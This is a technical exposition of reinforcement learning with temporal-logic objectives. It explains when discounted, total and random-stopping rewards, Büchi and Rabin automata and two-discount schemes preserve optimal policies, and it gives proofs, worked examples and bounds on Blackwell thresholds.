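*Omega-Regular Reward Machines* (Hahn, Perez and colleagues, 2023) gives an example of a patrol robot that has to keep visiting the four corner rooms of an office, A, B, C and D. An electrical wire hangs in the corridor between A and B. The robot can reach B through D and C and then retrace its steps, or it can try to fix the wire, which disables the robot with probability 1/5 but otherwise opens the shorter loop. The reward machine gives a reward for each completed round.

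Suppose all corridors have the same length and the repair takes no time. A safe round then has six corridors and a short round has four. If y is the discount over two corridors, the safe patrol is worth y³/(1 − y³) and the risky one is worth 0.8y²/(1 − y²). The safe patrol is worth more only if y + y² > 4, which is impossible because y is less than 1. In this office, an agent rewarded for each round therefore tries to fix the wire, whatever the discount factor.

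*Eventual Discounting Temporal Logic Counterfactual Experience Replay* proposes discounting only at visits to accepting states. Any run with infinitely many visits then scores 1/(1 − γ), however far apart the visits are. In the example with actions A and B, A has value 1/(1 − γ) and B has α times that value, so the agent chooses A. The tail bound no longer holds under this rule, because two runs can agree for a million steps without a visit and still differ by the full 1/(1 − γ).

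### Why no other discounted reward works

These examples leave open whether another reward would succeed under ordinary discounting. A threshold on the score captures reachability exactly, but an agent maximises its expected score, which, as Hahn and colleagues point out in the patrol example, is different from maximising the probability that the score passes a threshold. Alur and colleagues prove that, because of this difference, no discounted reward works for all transition probabilities, even for reachability. For fixed states, actions and labels, and for every reward machine and discount factor, there are transition probabilities under which a reward-optimal policy does not maximise the probability of reaching b.

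The environment has four states, s₀ to s₃, and only s₁ has the label b. The agent starts in s₀ and chooses once between two actions:

- a₁ leads to s₁ with probability p and otherwise to s₃.
- a₂ leads to s₂. From there, the agent moves on to s₁ with probability q at each step and otherwise stays in s₂.

The agent can never leave s₁ or s₃. (The original has one further probability, which the proof sets to 1.)

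Suppose some reward machine and some γ work for all p and q. When p = 1 and q = 0, action a₁ always produces the run s₀ s₁ s₁ … , which reaches b, and action a₂ always produces the run s₀ s₂ s₂ … , which never does. Let G be the score of the first run and W the score of the second. If G were no higher than W, a₂ would be reward-optimal despite never reaching b, so G must exceed W by some ε > 0.

The rest of the proof moves q slightly above 0 and p slightly below 1:

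1. Choose t so that γᵗ/(1 − γ) ≤ ε/4. By the tail bound, any run that agrees with s₀ s₂ s₂ … for t steps scores at most W + ε/4.
2. Choose q > 0 so small that (1 − (1 − q)ᵗ)/(1 − γ) ≤ ε/4. Under a₂, the agent is still in s₂ after t attempts with probability (1 − q)ᵗ, and its score is then at most W + ε/4. In all other cases its score is at most 1/(1 − γ), and together these cases add at most ε/4 to the expectation. Action a₂ is therefore worth at most W + ε/2.
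3. Choose p < 1 so close to 1 that (1 − p)G ≤ ε/4. Action a₁ is worth at least pG, because rewards are never negative, and pG is at least G − ε/4 = W + 3ε/4.

So a₁ is worth more than a₂, and a reward-optimal agent takes a₁. It then reaches b with probability p < 1, although a₂ would have led it to b with probability 1, because q > 0. The designer's reward therefore fails for this p and q.

The designer fixes the reward and γ first. These determine ε and t, and q and p are chosen last. This order matters because a suitable discounted reward would exist if the designer knew p and q in advance.

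The proof does not depend on the number of states in the reward machine. It uses only the numbers G and W and the tail bound, which are also available for a bounded reward that depends on the entire history, so more memory cannot help. The rewards must be bounded, however. A reward of γ⁻ᵏ for reaching b for the first time at step k exactly cancels the discount, so every run that reaches b scores 1, and the expected score equals the probability of reaching b. But at γ = 0.99, the reward for arriving at step 1,000 would have to be about 23,000, and later arrivals would need even larger rewards. No finite reward machine can produce all these rewards, because it has only finitely many different reward values.

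The theorem is about reachability, but its proof also covers recurrence and persistence. In the environment it uses, an agent that reaches s₁ stays there forever, so once b holds, it holds at every later step. The formulas ◇b, □◇b and ◇□b therefore hold for exactly the same runs in this environment, so the proof rules out a translation for all three.

Alur and colleagues note that a small change to the proof also covers safety. One way is to set p = 1/2 and give the label b to every state except s₁, which now stands for a hazard. At q = 0, a₂ avoids the hazard with probability 1 and a₁ with probability 1/2, so the reward must give a₂ a strictly higher value. If q rises slightly above 0, the value of a₂ barely changes, so the agent still chooses it, even though a₂ now leads to the hazard with probability 1.

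Both versions rest on the contrast seen in the corridor, where a satisfaction probability jumps while a discounted value changes continuously. Here the probability that a₂ eventually leads to s₁ jumps from 0 to 1 as soon as q exceeds 0. Littman and colleagues describe the same jump for "always g" in an environment where an action keeps the agent in the good state with a given probability at each step. The action is certain to satisfy the objective if this probability is exactly 1, but almost surely fails if it is even slightly lower.

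### A gamble and a patient action

This quickly becomes a practical problem. Let p = 0.9 and q = 0.01 in the same environment. Then a₁ is a gamble that reaches the goal immediately with probability 0.9, while a₂ succeeds with probability 0.01 per step and so eventually succeeds with probability 1. The agent receives a reward of 1 on arrival in s₁.

The gamble is worth 0.9. Let V be the value of being in s₂. The next attempt either succeeds and earns 1, or leaves the agent in s₂ one step later, so V = q + (1 − q)γV. It takes one step to get to s₂, which makes the patient action worth

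γV = γq/(1 − (1 − q)γ).

At γ = 0.99 this is about 0.50, so the agent gambles. Setting the expression above 0.9 and solving for γ gives γ > 9/(9 + q), or about 0.9989 for q = 0.01. The threshold rises as the patient action slows down:

| Success per step, q | Average number of attempts | Value of the patient action at γ = 0.99 | γ must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 0.908 | 0.98901 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 0.497 | 0.99889 |
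| 0.001 | 1,000 | 0.090 | 0.999889 |
| 0.0001 | 10,000 | 0.0098 | 0.9999889 |

The patient action reaches the goal with probability 1 in every row. The condition on γ is easier to interpret as a condition on 1/(1 − γ), the average length of a process that ends after each step with probability 1 − γ. This length has to exceed 1 + 9/q, roughly nine times the average number of attempts. A higher success probability for the gamble also raises the threshold on γ. If that probability is 0.99 and q is still 0.01, γ has to exceed 0.9998.

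For any particular p and q, a designer could raise γ far enough. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) proves that, under an assumption about the product MDP, some reward bound and discount factor similarly suffice for Büchi objectives. But the required γ depends on probabilities the designer does not know.

Adding a penalty for entering s₃ while keeping γ = 0.99 does not remove this dependence, just as no single penalty worked in the earlier example with two bad states. A penalty of 9 makes the gamble worth 0 at p = 0.9, so the agent chooses the patient action no matter how slow it is. At p = 0.99 the gamble is worth 0.90, so the agent gambles again when q = 0.01.

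Discounting is equivalent to stopping at random, so the patient action's value of about 0.50 is also the probability that it succeeds before a random deadline. Littman and colleagues build a logic on this idea, geometric linear temporal logic (GLTL), in which "eventually b" requires b to hold within k steps, where k is drawn from a geometric distribution. An agent that maximises a discounted reward for first reaching b pursues this objective, and it is right to gamble when the deadline is likely to come before the patient action succeeds.

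### Objectives with a fixed deadline

Discounted reward can exactly express a temporal objective that has a fixed deadline. Yang and colleagues call an objective finitary if there is a horizon H such that any two runs with the same first H labels either both satisfy it or both violate it. Examples are b ∧ ○b, "b at the first two steps", where H is 2, and "reach the charger within 100 steps". The finitary objectives are exactly those that are both safety and reachability objectives in Manna and Pnueli's broad sense, so finitely many steps are always enough to determine whether a run succeeds or fails.

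A label-only reward machine can express such an objective by storing the labels until it has read H of them. There are finitely many label sequences of this length, so the machine needs only finitely many states. It gives a reward of 1 at step H if the sequence satisfies the objective, and 0 otherwise. The expected score is γᴴ times the satisfaction probability, for every policy in every environment. Changing the reward from 1 to γ⁻ᴴ makes the expected score equal to the satisfaction probability. For H = 100 and γ = 0.99, this reward is about 2.73. The reward stays bounded because H is known in advance.

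Among ω-regular objectives, only finitary ones, whose verdict is always settled within a fixed number of steps, have an optimality-preserving translation to discounted reward. To see why, take a deterministic Rabin automaton for an objective that is not finitary. Call a state settled if all continuations from it lead to the same verdict. Because no fixed number of steps always settles the verdict, there are arbitrarily long paths through unsettled states, and a long enough path visits some unsettled state twice. Let u be the labels up to the first visit and v the labels between the two visits. Because the repeated state is unsettled, it has a continuation x that leads to the opposite verdict from u v v v …, no matter how many times v occurs before x.

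We can now build an environment like the one in the theorem. The patient action produces u and then repeats v, and after each repetition the agent leaves the loop with probability q and continues with x. At q = 0 the agent stays in the loop forever, and at any q above 0 it almost surely leaves. Exactly one of these outcomes satisfies the objective. The gamble leads to a satisfying run with probability p and to a violating one otherwise. If staying in the loop violates the objective and continuing with x satisfies it, the proof for reachability applies. In the opposite case, the proof for safety applies.

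A designer who needs discounting can replace recurrence with a version with a deadline, such as "b at least once in every 100 steps, for the first 10,000 steps". Discounted reward can express this version exactly, but the reward comes very late. At γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 at step 10,000 adds about 2 × 10⁻⁴⁴ to the score.

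## What an undiscounted total can express, and the random-stopping reduction for recurrence

Under total reward, a reward of 1 counts the same at step 10 and at step 10,000, so an agent loses nothing by waiting. Total reward can therefore express reachability and safety exactly. Recurrence and persistence are a problem because the natural rewards for them add up to infinity.

### One payment or one charge

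For reachability, a label-only reward machine with two states gives a reward of 1 at the first b and 0 at every other step. A run's total is 1 if it reaches b and 0 otherwise, so the expected total equals the satisfaction probability for every policy in every MDP. In the earlier choice between a gamble and a patient action, the gamble is now worth 0.9, and the patient action is worth 1 for every q above 0 and 0 at q = 0. The expected total therefore jumps at q = 0, as the satisfaction probability does.

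The same machine works for "reach b and avoid c on the way" if it gives no reward once c has occurred. For safety, the machine gives a reward of −1 at the first step where b fails. The expected total is then the satisfaction probability minus 1, which ranks all policies correctly.

Safety needs this negative reward. Some definitions of total reward, such as that of Latha and colleagues, allow only nonnegative rewards, and then no reward machine can express safety for all transition probabilities. In the earlier environment, a₁ leads to a hazard with probability 1/2, while a₂ leads to a state from which the agent enters the hazard with probability q at each step. At q = 0, a₂ is safe, so it must have a higher value than a₁, whose value v is therefore finite. Since nonnegative rewards can only accumulate, the safe run has accumulated more than v after some number of steps t. If q is positive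 but small enough, the agent is very likely to last t steps, so a₂ still has a value above v. The rewards then favor a₂, even though it almost surely ends in the hazard and a₁ avoids the hazard half the time.

### When the total is infinite

The obvious reward for recurrence, □◇b, is 1 for each visit to b. A run's total is then infinite exactly when the run satisfies recurrence, so the total separates good runs from bad ones, which no threshold on a discounted score can do. The problem arises when we take expectations. Suppose one action takes the robot to its charger permanently with probability 0.01 and otherwise disables it, while another takes it there permanently with probability 1. Both actions have an infinite expected total, since 0.01 × ∞ is still infinite, so expected total reward cannot rank one above the other.

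Even a policy that never satisfies recurrence can have an infinite expected total. In the corridor, let the robot drive to the charger and, after its k-th step there, decide with probability 1/(k + 1) to leave for cell 1 and stay there. The probability that it has not decided to leave after k steps is

1/2 × 2/3 × … × k/(k + 1) = 1/(k + 1).

This goes to zero, so the robot almost surely leaves and violates recurrence. But its expected number of steps on the charger is at least 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, which is infinite, so this policy is optimal for the reward.

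For persistence, ◇□b, the corresponding reward is −1 for each step at which b fails. The total is finite exactly when the run satisfies persistence, and the expected total is −∞ if persistence fails with positive probability. This reward works in environments where some policy achieves persistence with probability 1. In a finite MDP, such a policy can reach an end component where b always holds after finitely many failures on average, so the best expected total is finite, and any policy that attains it must satisfy persistence almost surely. If no policy achieves persistence with probability 1, every policy has an expected total of −∞, so the reward doesn't distinguish a policy that succeeds with probability 0.99 from one that succeeds with probability 0.

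Rewarding only the first 1,000 visits would keep the total finite, but a run with exactly 1,000 visits would then get the same total as one with infinitely many. In 2018, Hahn and colleagues proposed replacing the fixed cap with a random one.

### Stopping after a random number of visits

The construction has four steps:

1. Translate the objective into a limit-deterministic Büchi automaton, a type explained below, and mark its accepting transitions. For recurrence, the two-state automaton with states *on* and *off* is enough, and every b produces an accepting transition.
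2. Form the product of the environment and the automaton.
3. Choose a number ζ between 0 and 1. After each accepting transition, stop the run with probability 1 − ζ, and otherwise let it continue as before.
4. Give a reward of 1 for stopping and 0 for everything else.

None of these steps uses the transition function P. *Alternating Good-for-MDP Automata* describes a version from 2022 in which the program monitoring the run tosses a biased coin at each accepting transition to decide whether the learner receives a reward.

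A run survives N accepting transitions with probability ζᴺ, so it stops with probability 1 − ζᴺ. With infinitely many accepting transitions, ζᴺ goes to zero and the run stops with probability 1, which is the correct score for a run that satisfies the objective. A run with only finitely many should score 0, but it receives some false credit:

| ζ | 10 visits | 100 visits | 1,000 visits | Infinitely many |
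|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 9.6% | 63.4% | 99.996% | 100% |
| 0.999 | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63.2% | 100% |
| 0.9999 | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 100% |

In a later paper, Hahn and colleagues interpret stopping as declaring, after a single accepting transition, that such transitions will recur forever. Raising ζ means waiting for more evidence before declaring this.

The expected reward is now a probability, so it can no longer diverge. The two actions whose expected rewards were both infinite now have expected rewards of 0.01 and 1, provided the disabled robot makes no accepting transitions. Waiting also doesn't reduce the expected reward. If the gamble and the patient action lead to a state where b holds forever, their expected rewards are 0.9 and 1 for every ζ and every q above 0. Under discounting, the required γ depended on how slow the patient action was.

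### How large ζ has to be

Hahn and colleagues prove, as their main theorem, that every finite product MDP has a ζ₀ below 1 such that, for all ζ above ζ₀, every policy that maximises the probability of stopping also maximises the probability of satisfying the objective.

The proof bounds the false credit. For a memoryless policy on the product, let *a* be its probability of producing infinitely many accepting transitions, and let p(ζ) be its probability of stopping. Let f be the expected number of accepting transitions before the run settles in an end component. Then

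a ≤ p(ζ) ≤ a + (1 − ζ)f.

The first inequality holds because every run with infinitely many accepting transitions almost surely stops. For the second, a failing run settles in a component with no accepting transitions, so it can gain credit only before then. If it makes N accepting transitions, its credit is 1 − ζᴺ, which is at most N(1 − ζ). Averaging over runs gives at most (1 − ζ)f.

There are finitely many deterministic memoryless policies on the product. Let δ be the gap between the best value of *a* and the next best, and let F be the largest f. If (1 − ζ)F is less than δ, the false credit of any suboptimal policy is too small to make up the difference.

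Suppose one action leads to exactly 100 accepting transitions and then none, while another satisfies the objective with probability 0.5 and otherwise produces no accepting transitions. At ζ = 0.99, the first scores 0.634, so the agent wrongly chooses it. The proof's condition is 100(1 − ζ) < 0.5, or ζ > 0.995, but the exact threshold is about 0.9931.

Both F and δ depend on P. Imagine a worn charger that serves the robot at every step but disables it permanently with probability ε after each one. The robot almost surely breaks down, so recurrence has probability 0, but it makes 1/ε visits on average. If x is the probability of stopping, then x = (1 − ζ) + ζ(1 − ε)x, so

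x = (1 − ζ)/(1 − ζ(1 − ε)).

At ζ = 0.99 and ε = 0.001, this is about 0.91, so an agent would prefer the worn charger to a route that satisfies recurrence with probability 0.9. To prevent this, ζ must exceed 1/(1 + 9ε), which is about 0.9911 for ε = 0.001 and 0.99991 for ε = 0.00001. No single ζ works for every ε. Chang and Bansal (2026), in *Q-Learning for Reachability in MEC-Free MDPs*, also criticize these translations because the threshold depends on probabilities the learner does not know, so nobody can guarantee in advance that a chosen ζ is high enough.

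The exception is when some policy satisfies the objective with probability 1, in which case every ζ between 0 and 1 works. An optimal policy must then stop with probability 1, so it cannot have any chance of settling in a component without accepting transitions. If it did, it could get there after finitely many coin tosses without stopping, and it would then never stop.

In practice, small values of ζ can still mislead a learner. Hahn and colleagues tested this in an environment with two routes. Route a has accepting transitions all the way but ends in a component without any, while route b has none on the way but ends in an accepting component. They ran Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action from sampled steps, for 20,000 episodes of 80 steps at each ζ. At low ζ the estimated values were practically equal, and the resulting policy, which chose between the routes at random,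 satisfied the objective with probability 0.5. For example, at ζ = 0.5, twenty temporary accepting transitions already give a score of 0.999999, which is hard to distinguish from 1 by sampling. Once ζ was high enough, the learner could tell the routes apart and the probability of satisfying the objective jumped to 1.

A designer who knows which transitions are possible, but not their probabilities, can avoid ζ. Palasamudram, Svoboda and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability*, point out that the set W of product states from which an agent can succeed with probability 1 depends only on which transitions are possible, and that the best satisfaction probability equals the best probability of reaching W. The designer can therefore compute W and a fixed policy that succeeds with probability 1 from every state in it, then give a reward of 1 when the agent first enters W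 and −1 the first time it departs from that policy afterward. Without the penalty, the agent could do anything after entering W and keep the reward. The expected total is the probability of entering W and following the fixed policy forever. It never exceeds the satisfaction probability, and its maximum equals the best satisfaction probability, so every reward-optimal policy is optimal for the objective. The same reward works for all probabilities that leave the same transitions possible.

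### The same reduction with earlier rewards

When ζ is close to 1, the reward for stopping comes late. A robot that satisfies recurrence makes 1/(1 − ζ) accepting transitions on average before it stops, which is 100 at ζ = 0.99 and 10,000 at ζ = 0.9999. *Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning with Omega-Regular Objectives* (Hahn, Perez and colleagues, 2020) therefore keeps the random stopping but gives a reward of 1 for every accepting transition, including the one at which the run stops.

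This changes the scale of the score and nothing else. Each accepting transition stops the run with probability 1 − ζ, and a run can stop only once, so for every policy

probability of stopping = (1 − ζ) × expected total reward.

The expected total is therefore at most 1/(1 − ζ), and the same policies remain optimal. At ζ = 0.99, a run with 100 visits has an expected total of 63.4, compared with a maximum of 100. This equals the discounted score of 100 consecutive visits at γ = 0.99, because the probability that the run is still going after i accepting transitions is ζⁱ. The reduction discounts once per visit instead of once per step, which is a simple case of state-dependent discounting.

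Even exact values do not always determine what the agent should do. Hahn and colleagues give the example of a product with one state and two actions, only one of which makes an accepting transition. Both actions have a stopping probability of 1, since the agent can always take the accepting one later. An agent that always breaks the tie in favor of the other action never satisfies the objective. Their software, Mungojerrie, chooses at random among all actions with the highest value, so the agent keeps returning to the accepting one.

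### Why Rabin rewards failed

In *A Learning Based Approach to Control Synthesis of Markov Decision Processes*, Sadigh, Kim and colleagues (2014) used an earlier method based on deterministic Rabin automata. For each Rabin pair (A, R), they gave a positive reward in states of A, a negative reward in states of R and 0 elsewhere, and optimised the discounted sum. They then checked which of the resulting policies satisfied the objective. Their theorem stated that if some policy succeeds with probability 1, this method finds such a policy for at least one pair, given a large enough penalty and discount factor.

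Hahn and colleagues refuted the theorem with a two-by-two grid. The robot starts in one corner, and the diagonally opposite cell is forbidden. The action "rest" keeps the robot where it is, and "go" moves it to the other cell in its row or the other cell in its column, each with probability 1/2. The robot has to settle forever in either of the two remaining cells. It can do so with probability 1 by choosing "go" once and then "rest" forever.

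The Rabin automaton has a separate pair for each of these two cells, and the reward for one pair makes only one cell attractive. A robot that lands in the other cell therefore leaves it, moving back to the start or into the forbidden cell with equal probability. If x is the probability of reaching the attractive cell from the start, then x = 1/2 + x/4, so x = 2/3. The same is true for the other pair, so each of the two learned policies succeeds with probability 2/3, and the method misses the policy that always succeeds.

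A second counterexample has only one pair, with R empty. The reward per visit leads the agent to risk failure for more frequent visits, as in the patrol robot's office.

A Büchi automaton avoids the first problem because it has only one kind of accepting transition, so the designer need not pick a pair in advance. Random stopping avoids the second because the frequency of visits hardly matters when ζ is close to 1. A Büchi condition also has no set R of states that the run may visit only finitely often, so the reduction only has to give credit for accepting transitions and never has to cancel it.

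### Guessing when persistence begins

The automaton needs a choice of moves because no deterministic Büchi automaton can recognise persistence. If one could, it would eventually make an accepting transition when given only b, because an endless run of b satisfies persistence. We could then give it one dash, followed by b until the next accepting transition, and repeat this forever. The automaton would make infinitely many accepting transitions on a sequence that contains infinitely many dashes and so violates persistence.

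A limit-deterministic Büchi automaton restricts the choice by having two parts. The first has no accepting transitions, the second is deterministic, and a run can cross from the first to the second only once. The earlier Büchi automaton for persistence, which waits and then jumps, has this form. The jump amounts to a guess that b will hold from then on.

In the product, crossing over is an extra action, so the agent makes the guess. In the corridor, a robot that crosses over in cell 1 fails at once. But it can wait until it is on the charger, cross over there and keep pushing right, which satisfies persistence with probability 1. It doesn't need to predict the future, because it can delay the guess until it has reached an end component where b always holds. The robot in the grid can likewise wait to see where it lands before it commits to a cell.

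Not every Büchi automaton allows this. *Good-for-MDPs Automata for Probabilistic Analysis and Reinforcement Learning* (Hahn, Perez and colleagues, 2019) gives one that accepts every infinite sequence over a two-letter alphabet, but only if the agent correctly guesses each next letter. If fair coin tosses determine the letters, the agent almost surely guesses wrong at some point, although every sequence satisfies the objective. Hahn, Perez and colleagues call automata that avoid this problem in every MDP "good for MDPs", and the usual limit-deterministic constructions produce such automata.

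For complicated objectives, the guess can be hard to learn. In the standard construction, the number of options the agent must choose among can grow exponentially with the size of the original automaton, and a wrong choice may be irreversible. Someone who knows P can find the right choice by working backwards from the accepting components, but a learner has to try the options. Hahn and colleagues therefore built "slim" automata, which offer at most two moves for each label. Size remains a problem, since constructing a good-for-MDPs Büchi automaton from an LTL formula can take time doubly exponential in the formula's length.

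### Why a Rabin automaton needs extra memory

Sadigh and colleagues' rewards failed, and changing the reward while keeping the same automaton does not always help. *An Impossibility Result in Automata-Theoretic Reinforcement Learning* (Hahn, Perez and colleagues, 2022) proves that for some Rabin automata no memoryless translation works. In a memoryless translation, the reward depends only on the automaton's moves and on parameters such as ζ, which the designer may choose even after learning P. The result covers discounted, total and average reward.

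The obstacle is that two acceptable behaviours can combine into an unacceptable one. Suppose a robot repeatedly travels from a hub to a left or right room and back, and must eventually always choose the same room. A Rabin automaton with states *hub*, *left* and *right* can recognise this using two pairs, one with A = {*left*} and R = {*right*}, and the other with A = {*right*} and R = {*left*}.

A fair coin now decides which options the robot gets. After heads, it chooses between an area where every round goes left and an area where each round goes left or right at random. After tails, it chooses between an area where every round goes right and the same random area. The robot succeeds with probability 1 if it always avoids the random area. The random area almost surely sends it to both rooms infinitely often.

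Suppose the reward depends only on the automaton's moves. Let L be the average reward of going left every round and R that of going right every round. The random area's average reward is (L + R)/2, which is at least the smaller of L and R. So whatever L and R are, choosing the random area is optimal for the reward after at least one of the two coin results, and some reward-optimal policy succeeds with probability at most 1/2. The same comparison works for discounted sums, because all rounds have the same length.

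Extra memory removes the obstacle. *Model-Free Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Games with Linear Temporal Logic Objectives* (2020) adds the index of the current Rabin pair to the state, which increases the number of states only linearly. In the example, the robot could then commit to one pair after seeing the coin, and the reward could depend on both that commitment and the room.

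## How close to one the discount factor must be

No discounted reward expresses reachability or recurrence for all transition probabilities. But in any one environment, a discount factor close enough to one makes the right policy optimal. Random stopping does the same for total reward once ζ is high enough, but it leaves ordinary steps undiscounted. Bozkurt, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Control Synthesis from Linear Temporal Logic Specifications using Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, point out that Q-learning may then settle on wrong values. Suppose the robot earns nothing in a state it can never leave. Without discounting, the value V of this state only has to satisfy V = V, which is true of every number, so a learner that starts with an estimate of 1 never lowers it. With a discount factor γ below 1, the equation is V = γV, whose only solution is 0.

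### Two discount factors

Bozkurt and colleagues therefore discount every step, but by different amounts. They form the product of the environment with a limit-deterministic Büchi automaton and use two discount factors, γ₁ and γ₂, with γ₂ much closer to 1:

- In an accepting state, the reward is 1 − γ₁, and all later rewards are multiplied by γ₁.
- In any other state, the reward is 0, and all later rewards are multiplied by γ₂.

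A run that stays in accepting states forever scores (1 − γ₁)(1 + γ₁ + γ₁² + …) = 1. Now suppose that a run visits an accepting state once every n steps. Its score x, counted from one of these visits, satisfies x = (1 − γ₁) + γ₁γ₂ⁿ⁻¹x, so

x = (1 − γ₁)/(1 − γ₁γ₂ⁿ⁻¹).

With γ₁ = 0.99, this gives the following scores.

| Steps per visit, n | γ₂ = 0.99 | γ₂ = 0.99999 | γ₂ = 0.9999999 |
|---|---|---|---|
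| 10 | 0.105 | 0.991 | 0.9999 |
| 100 | 0.016 | 0.911 | 0.999 |
| 1,000 | 0.010 | 0.504 | 0.990 |
| 10,000 | 0.010 | 0.096 | 0.910 |

The first column of scores is ordinary discounting with a single factor. As that factor approaches 1, x tends to 1/n, so the score measures how often the run visits accepting states. With two factors, the score is at least

1/(1 + (n − 1)(1 − γ₂)/(1 − γ₁)).

It therefore tends to 1 for every n if (1 − γ₂)/(1 − γ₁) goes to 0 as both factors approach 1. Setting 1 − γ₂ = (1 − γ₁)² is one way to ensure this. If the gap N between visits is random, its average replaces n, because the expected value of γ₂ᴺ is at least γ₂ raised to the expected value of N.

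A run that makes only N visits earns at most 1 − γ₁ᴺ, which goes to 0 as γ₁ approaches 1. The value of every memoryless policy on the product therefore tends to its satisfaction probability. Since there are finitely many such deterministic policies, the one with the highest value also has the highest satisfaction probability once both factors are high enough, as with random stopping.

The second discount factor reintroduces a penalty for waiting, which random stopping did not have. In the earlier choice between a gamble that succeeds with probability 0.9 and a patient action that succeeds with probability q per step, the agent chooses the patient action only if γ₂ is above 9/(9 + q), as under ordinary discounting. At γ₂ = 0.99999, it gambles whenever q is below about 0.00009.

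Bozkurt and colleagues used γ₁ = 0.99 and γ₂ = 0.99999 in two small grid worlds, training for 100,000 episodes in each. In one of them, the shortest route to a safe cell had a 0.2 chance of entering a forbidden cell, and the agent learned a detour that almost surely avoids it. The product had only 80 states. The theorem guarantees that a threshold exists but gives no way to compute it, so these values may be too low for other problems.

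### Converting to a single discount factor

Most algorithms expect one discount factor for all states. Alur and colleagues show how to convert a reward with a different factor γ(s) in each state s into one with a single factor γ_max, the largest of them. At each step from s, a program ends the run with probability 1 − γ(s)/γ_max. Otherwise it lets the step happen and multiplies the reward by γ_max/γ(s). The expected reward of the step is unchanged, and the weight of everything after it is still γ_max × γ(s)/γ_max = γ(s).

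In the two-discount scheme, γ_max is γ₂, so the program never ends a run in an ordinary state. In an accepting state, with γ₁ = 0.99 and γ₂ = 0.99999, it ends the run with probability 0.00999 and otherwise gives a reward of 0.0101 instead of 0.01. The converted scheme is random stopping with a slight discount on every step. The program only has to make a random choice, so it can run without access to P, but the guarantee still holds only for γ above a threshold that depends on P.

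Adding random termination cannot remove this dependence, because discounted values in the modified environment still vary continuously with the transition probabilities. So if an agent prefers the gamble when success is certain and q is 0, it still prefers the gamble when there is a slight risk of failure and q is slightly above 0, even though only the patient action is then optimal.

### Discounting only the visits

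*Eventual Discounting Temporal Logic Counterfactual Experience Replay* sets γ₂ to 1 in the two-discount scheme, so discounting happens only at visits to accepting states. The guarantee for this rule holds for every γ, with no threshold that γ must exceed.

Multiplied by 1 − γ, a policy's value V equals its probability of stopping under random stopping with ζ = γ, so a similar bound on false credit applies. If the policy's failing runs make m visits on average, then

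satisfaction probability ≤ (1 − γ)V ≤ satisfaction probability + m ln(1/γ).

The score is never below a policy's satisfaction probability and exceeds it by at most m ln(1/γ). If m is an upper bound for all policies, the policy with the highest score has a satisfaction probability within m ln(1/γ) of the best possible. The published bound is twice as large because its proof allows for errors in both directions. With m = 10 and γ = 0.99, the loss is at most about 0.1. With m = 1,000, a designer needs γ = 0.99999 to keep the loss to at most about 0.01.

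In a finite MDP, we need only consider deterministic memoryless policies on the product. There are finitely many of these, so a finite m exists. But m depends on P. For the worn charger, which breaks down with probability ε after each visit, m is 1/ε. If the agent can choose among infinitely many policies, m may be infinite, which makes the guarantee empty. For example, suppose the robot's docking speed affects how much the charger wears, so that the robot can make ε as close to 0 as it likes but never 0. Then for any γ, some docking speed scores close to 1 even though it almost surely fails. The paper describes such policies as indistinguishable from optimal ones for an extremely long time.

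### Blackwell optimality

These results show that a high enough discount factor exists. Calculating one is easier if we start with an ordinary reward and a single γ. A policy is Blackwell-optimal if it is optimal for every discount factor sufficiently close to 1. The Blackwell threshold is the smallest number such that, for every γ above it, every discount-optimal policy is Blackwell-optimal. If reaching the goal gives a reward of 1, the threshold for the choice between the gamble and the patient action is 9/(9 + q).

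Every finite MDP has such a threshold. The values v(s) of a deterministic memoryless policy solve one linear equation per state,

v(s) = r(s) + γ Σ P(s, s′)v(s′),

where r and P are the rewards and transition probabilities under that policy. Solving these equations gives each v(s) as a fraction with polynomials in γ above and below the line. The difference between two policies' values is also such a fraction, so it is either zero for every γ or zero for only finitely many. There are finitely many deterministic memoryless policies, and hence a last γ below 1 at which any two of their values cross. Beyond it, the ranking of these policies in each state no longer changes.

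A Blackwell-optimal policy also maximises the long-run average. If a memoryless policy has average reward g, its discounted value is g/(1 − γ) plus a remainder that stays bounded as γ approaches 1. The discounted value of a policy with a higher average g′ would therefore exceed it by about (g′ − g)/(1 − γ) when γ is close to 1, and this gap grows without limit as γ approaches 1.

A policy can be average-optimal without being Blackwell-optimal. Suppose that action a gives a reward of 1 immediately and nothing afterwards, while action b never gives any reward. Both have an average reward of 0, so both are average-optimal. But a is worth 1 more than b at every discount factor, so only a is Blackwell-optimal.

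A series of other criteria lies between these two. *Thresholds for Sensitive Optimality and Blackwell Optimality in Stochastic Games* (Gaubert, Grand-Clément and Katz, 2025) describes them by expanding the discounted value in powers of 1 − γ. The first term contains the average. If two policies tie on it, the next term breaks the tie, as it does for a and b, and so on. With n states, a policy that is best on the first n terms, compared in this order, is Blackwell-optimal.

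Raising γ above the Blackwell threshold corrects the agent's impatience but not an unsuitable reward. The patrol robot that earns a reward for each round will risk the repair at every discount factor, and the repair also gives it the higher average. But if a reward expresses the objective under the limit-average criterion, discounting it with γ close enough to one also works. One example is the label-only reward machine for reachability, which gives a reward of 1 at every step from the first b on. Above the threshold, every discount-optimal policy for this reward is also average-optimal, so it maximises the probability of reaching b.

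### Thresholds in numbers

*Sharper Bounds on the Thresholds for Sensitive and Blackwell Optimality* (Allamigeon, Gaubert and colleagues, 2026) gives the best bounds so far. It proves them for two-player games in which one of the players controls each state; an MDP is the one-player case. The games have n states, integer rewards of at most W in absolute value, and transition probabilities with common denominator M.

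Their bounds use the interest rate ρ = (1 − γ)/γ, which goes to 0 as γ approaches 1. Its inverse, 1/ρ, is 1/(1 − γ) − 1. Every γ with

1/ρ > 4 · W · Mⁿ⁻¹ · C(n)

is above the Blackwell threshold. Here C(n) is the number of ways to choose half of n + 1 objects, rounding the half down. For n = 10 it is 462.

The proof compares only policies that differ in a single state, because a policy is discount-optimal if no change of action in one state improves it. For each such pair, the sign of a polynomial in ρ with integer coefficients determines which policy is better. The Blackwell threshold, expressed as an interest rate, is a positive root of one of these polynomials. Allamigeon and colleagues show that no coefficient exceeds H = 2 · W · Mⁿ⁻¹ · C(n) in absolute value.

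A bound due to Cauchy then shows that the root cannot be too close to 0. After dividing out any common power of ρ, the constant term is a nonzero integer, so its absolute value is at least 1. The other terms add up to at most H(ρ + ρ² + …) in absolute value, which is less than 1 if ρ is below 1/(2H). They therefore cannot cancel the constant term, so there is no positive root below 1/(2H).

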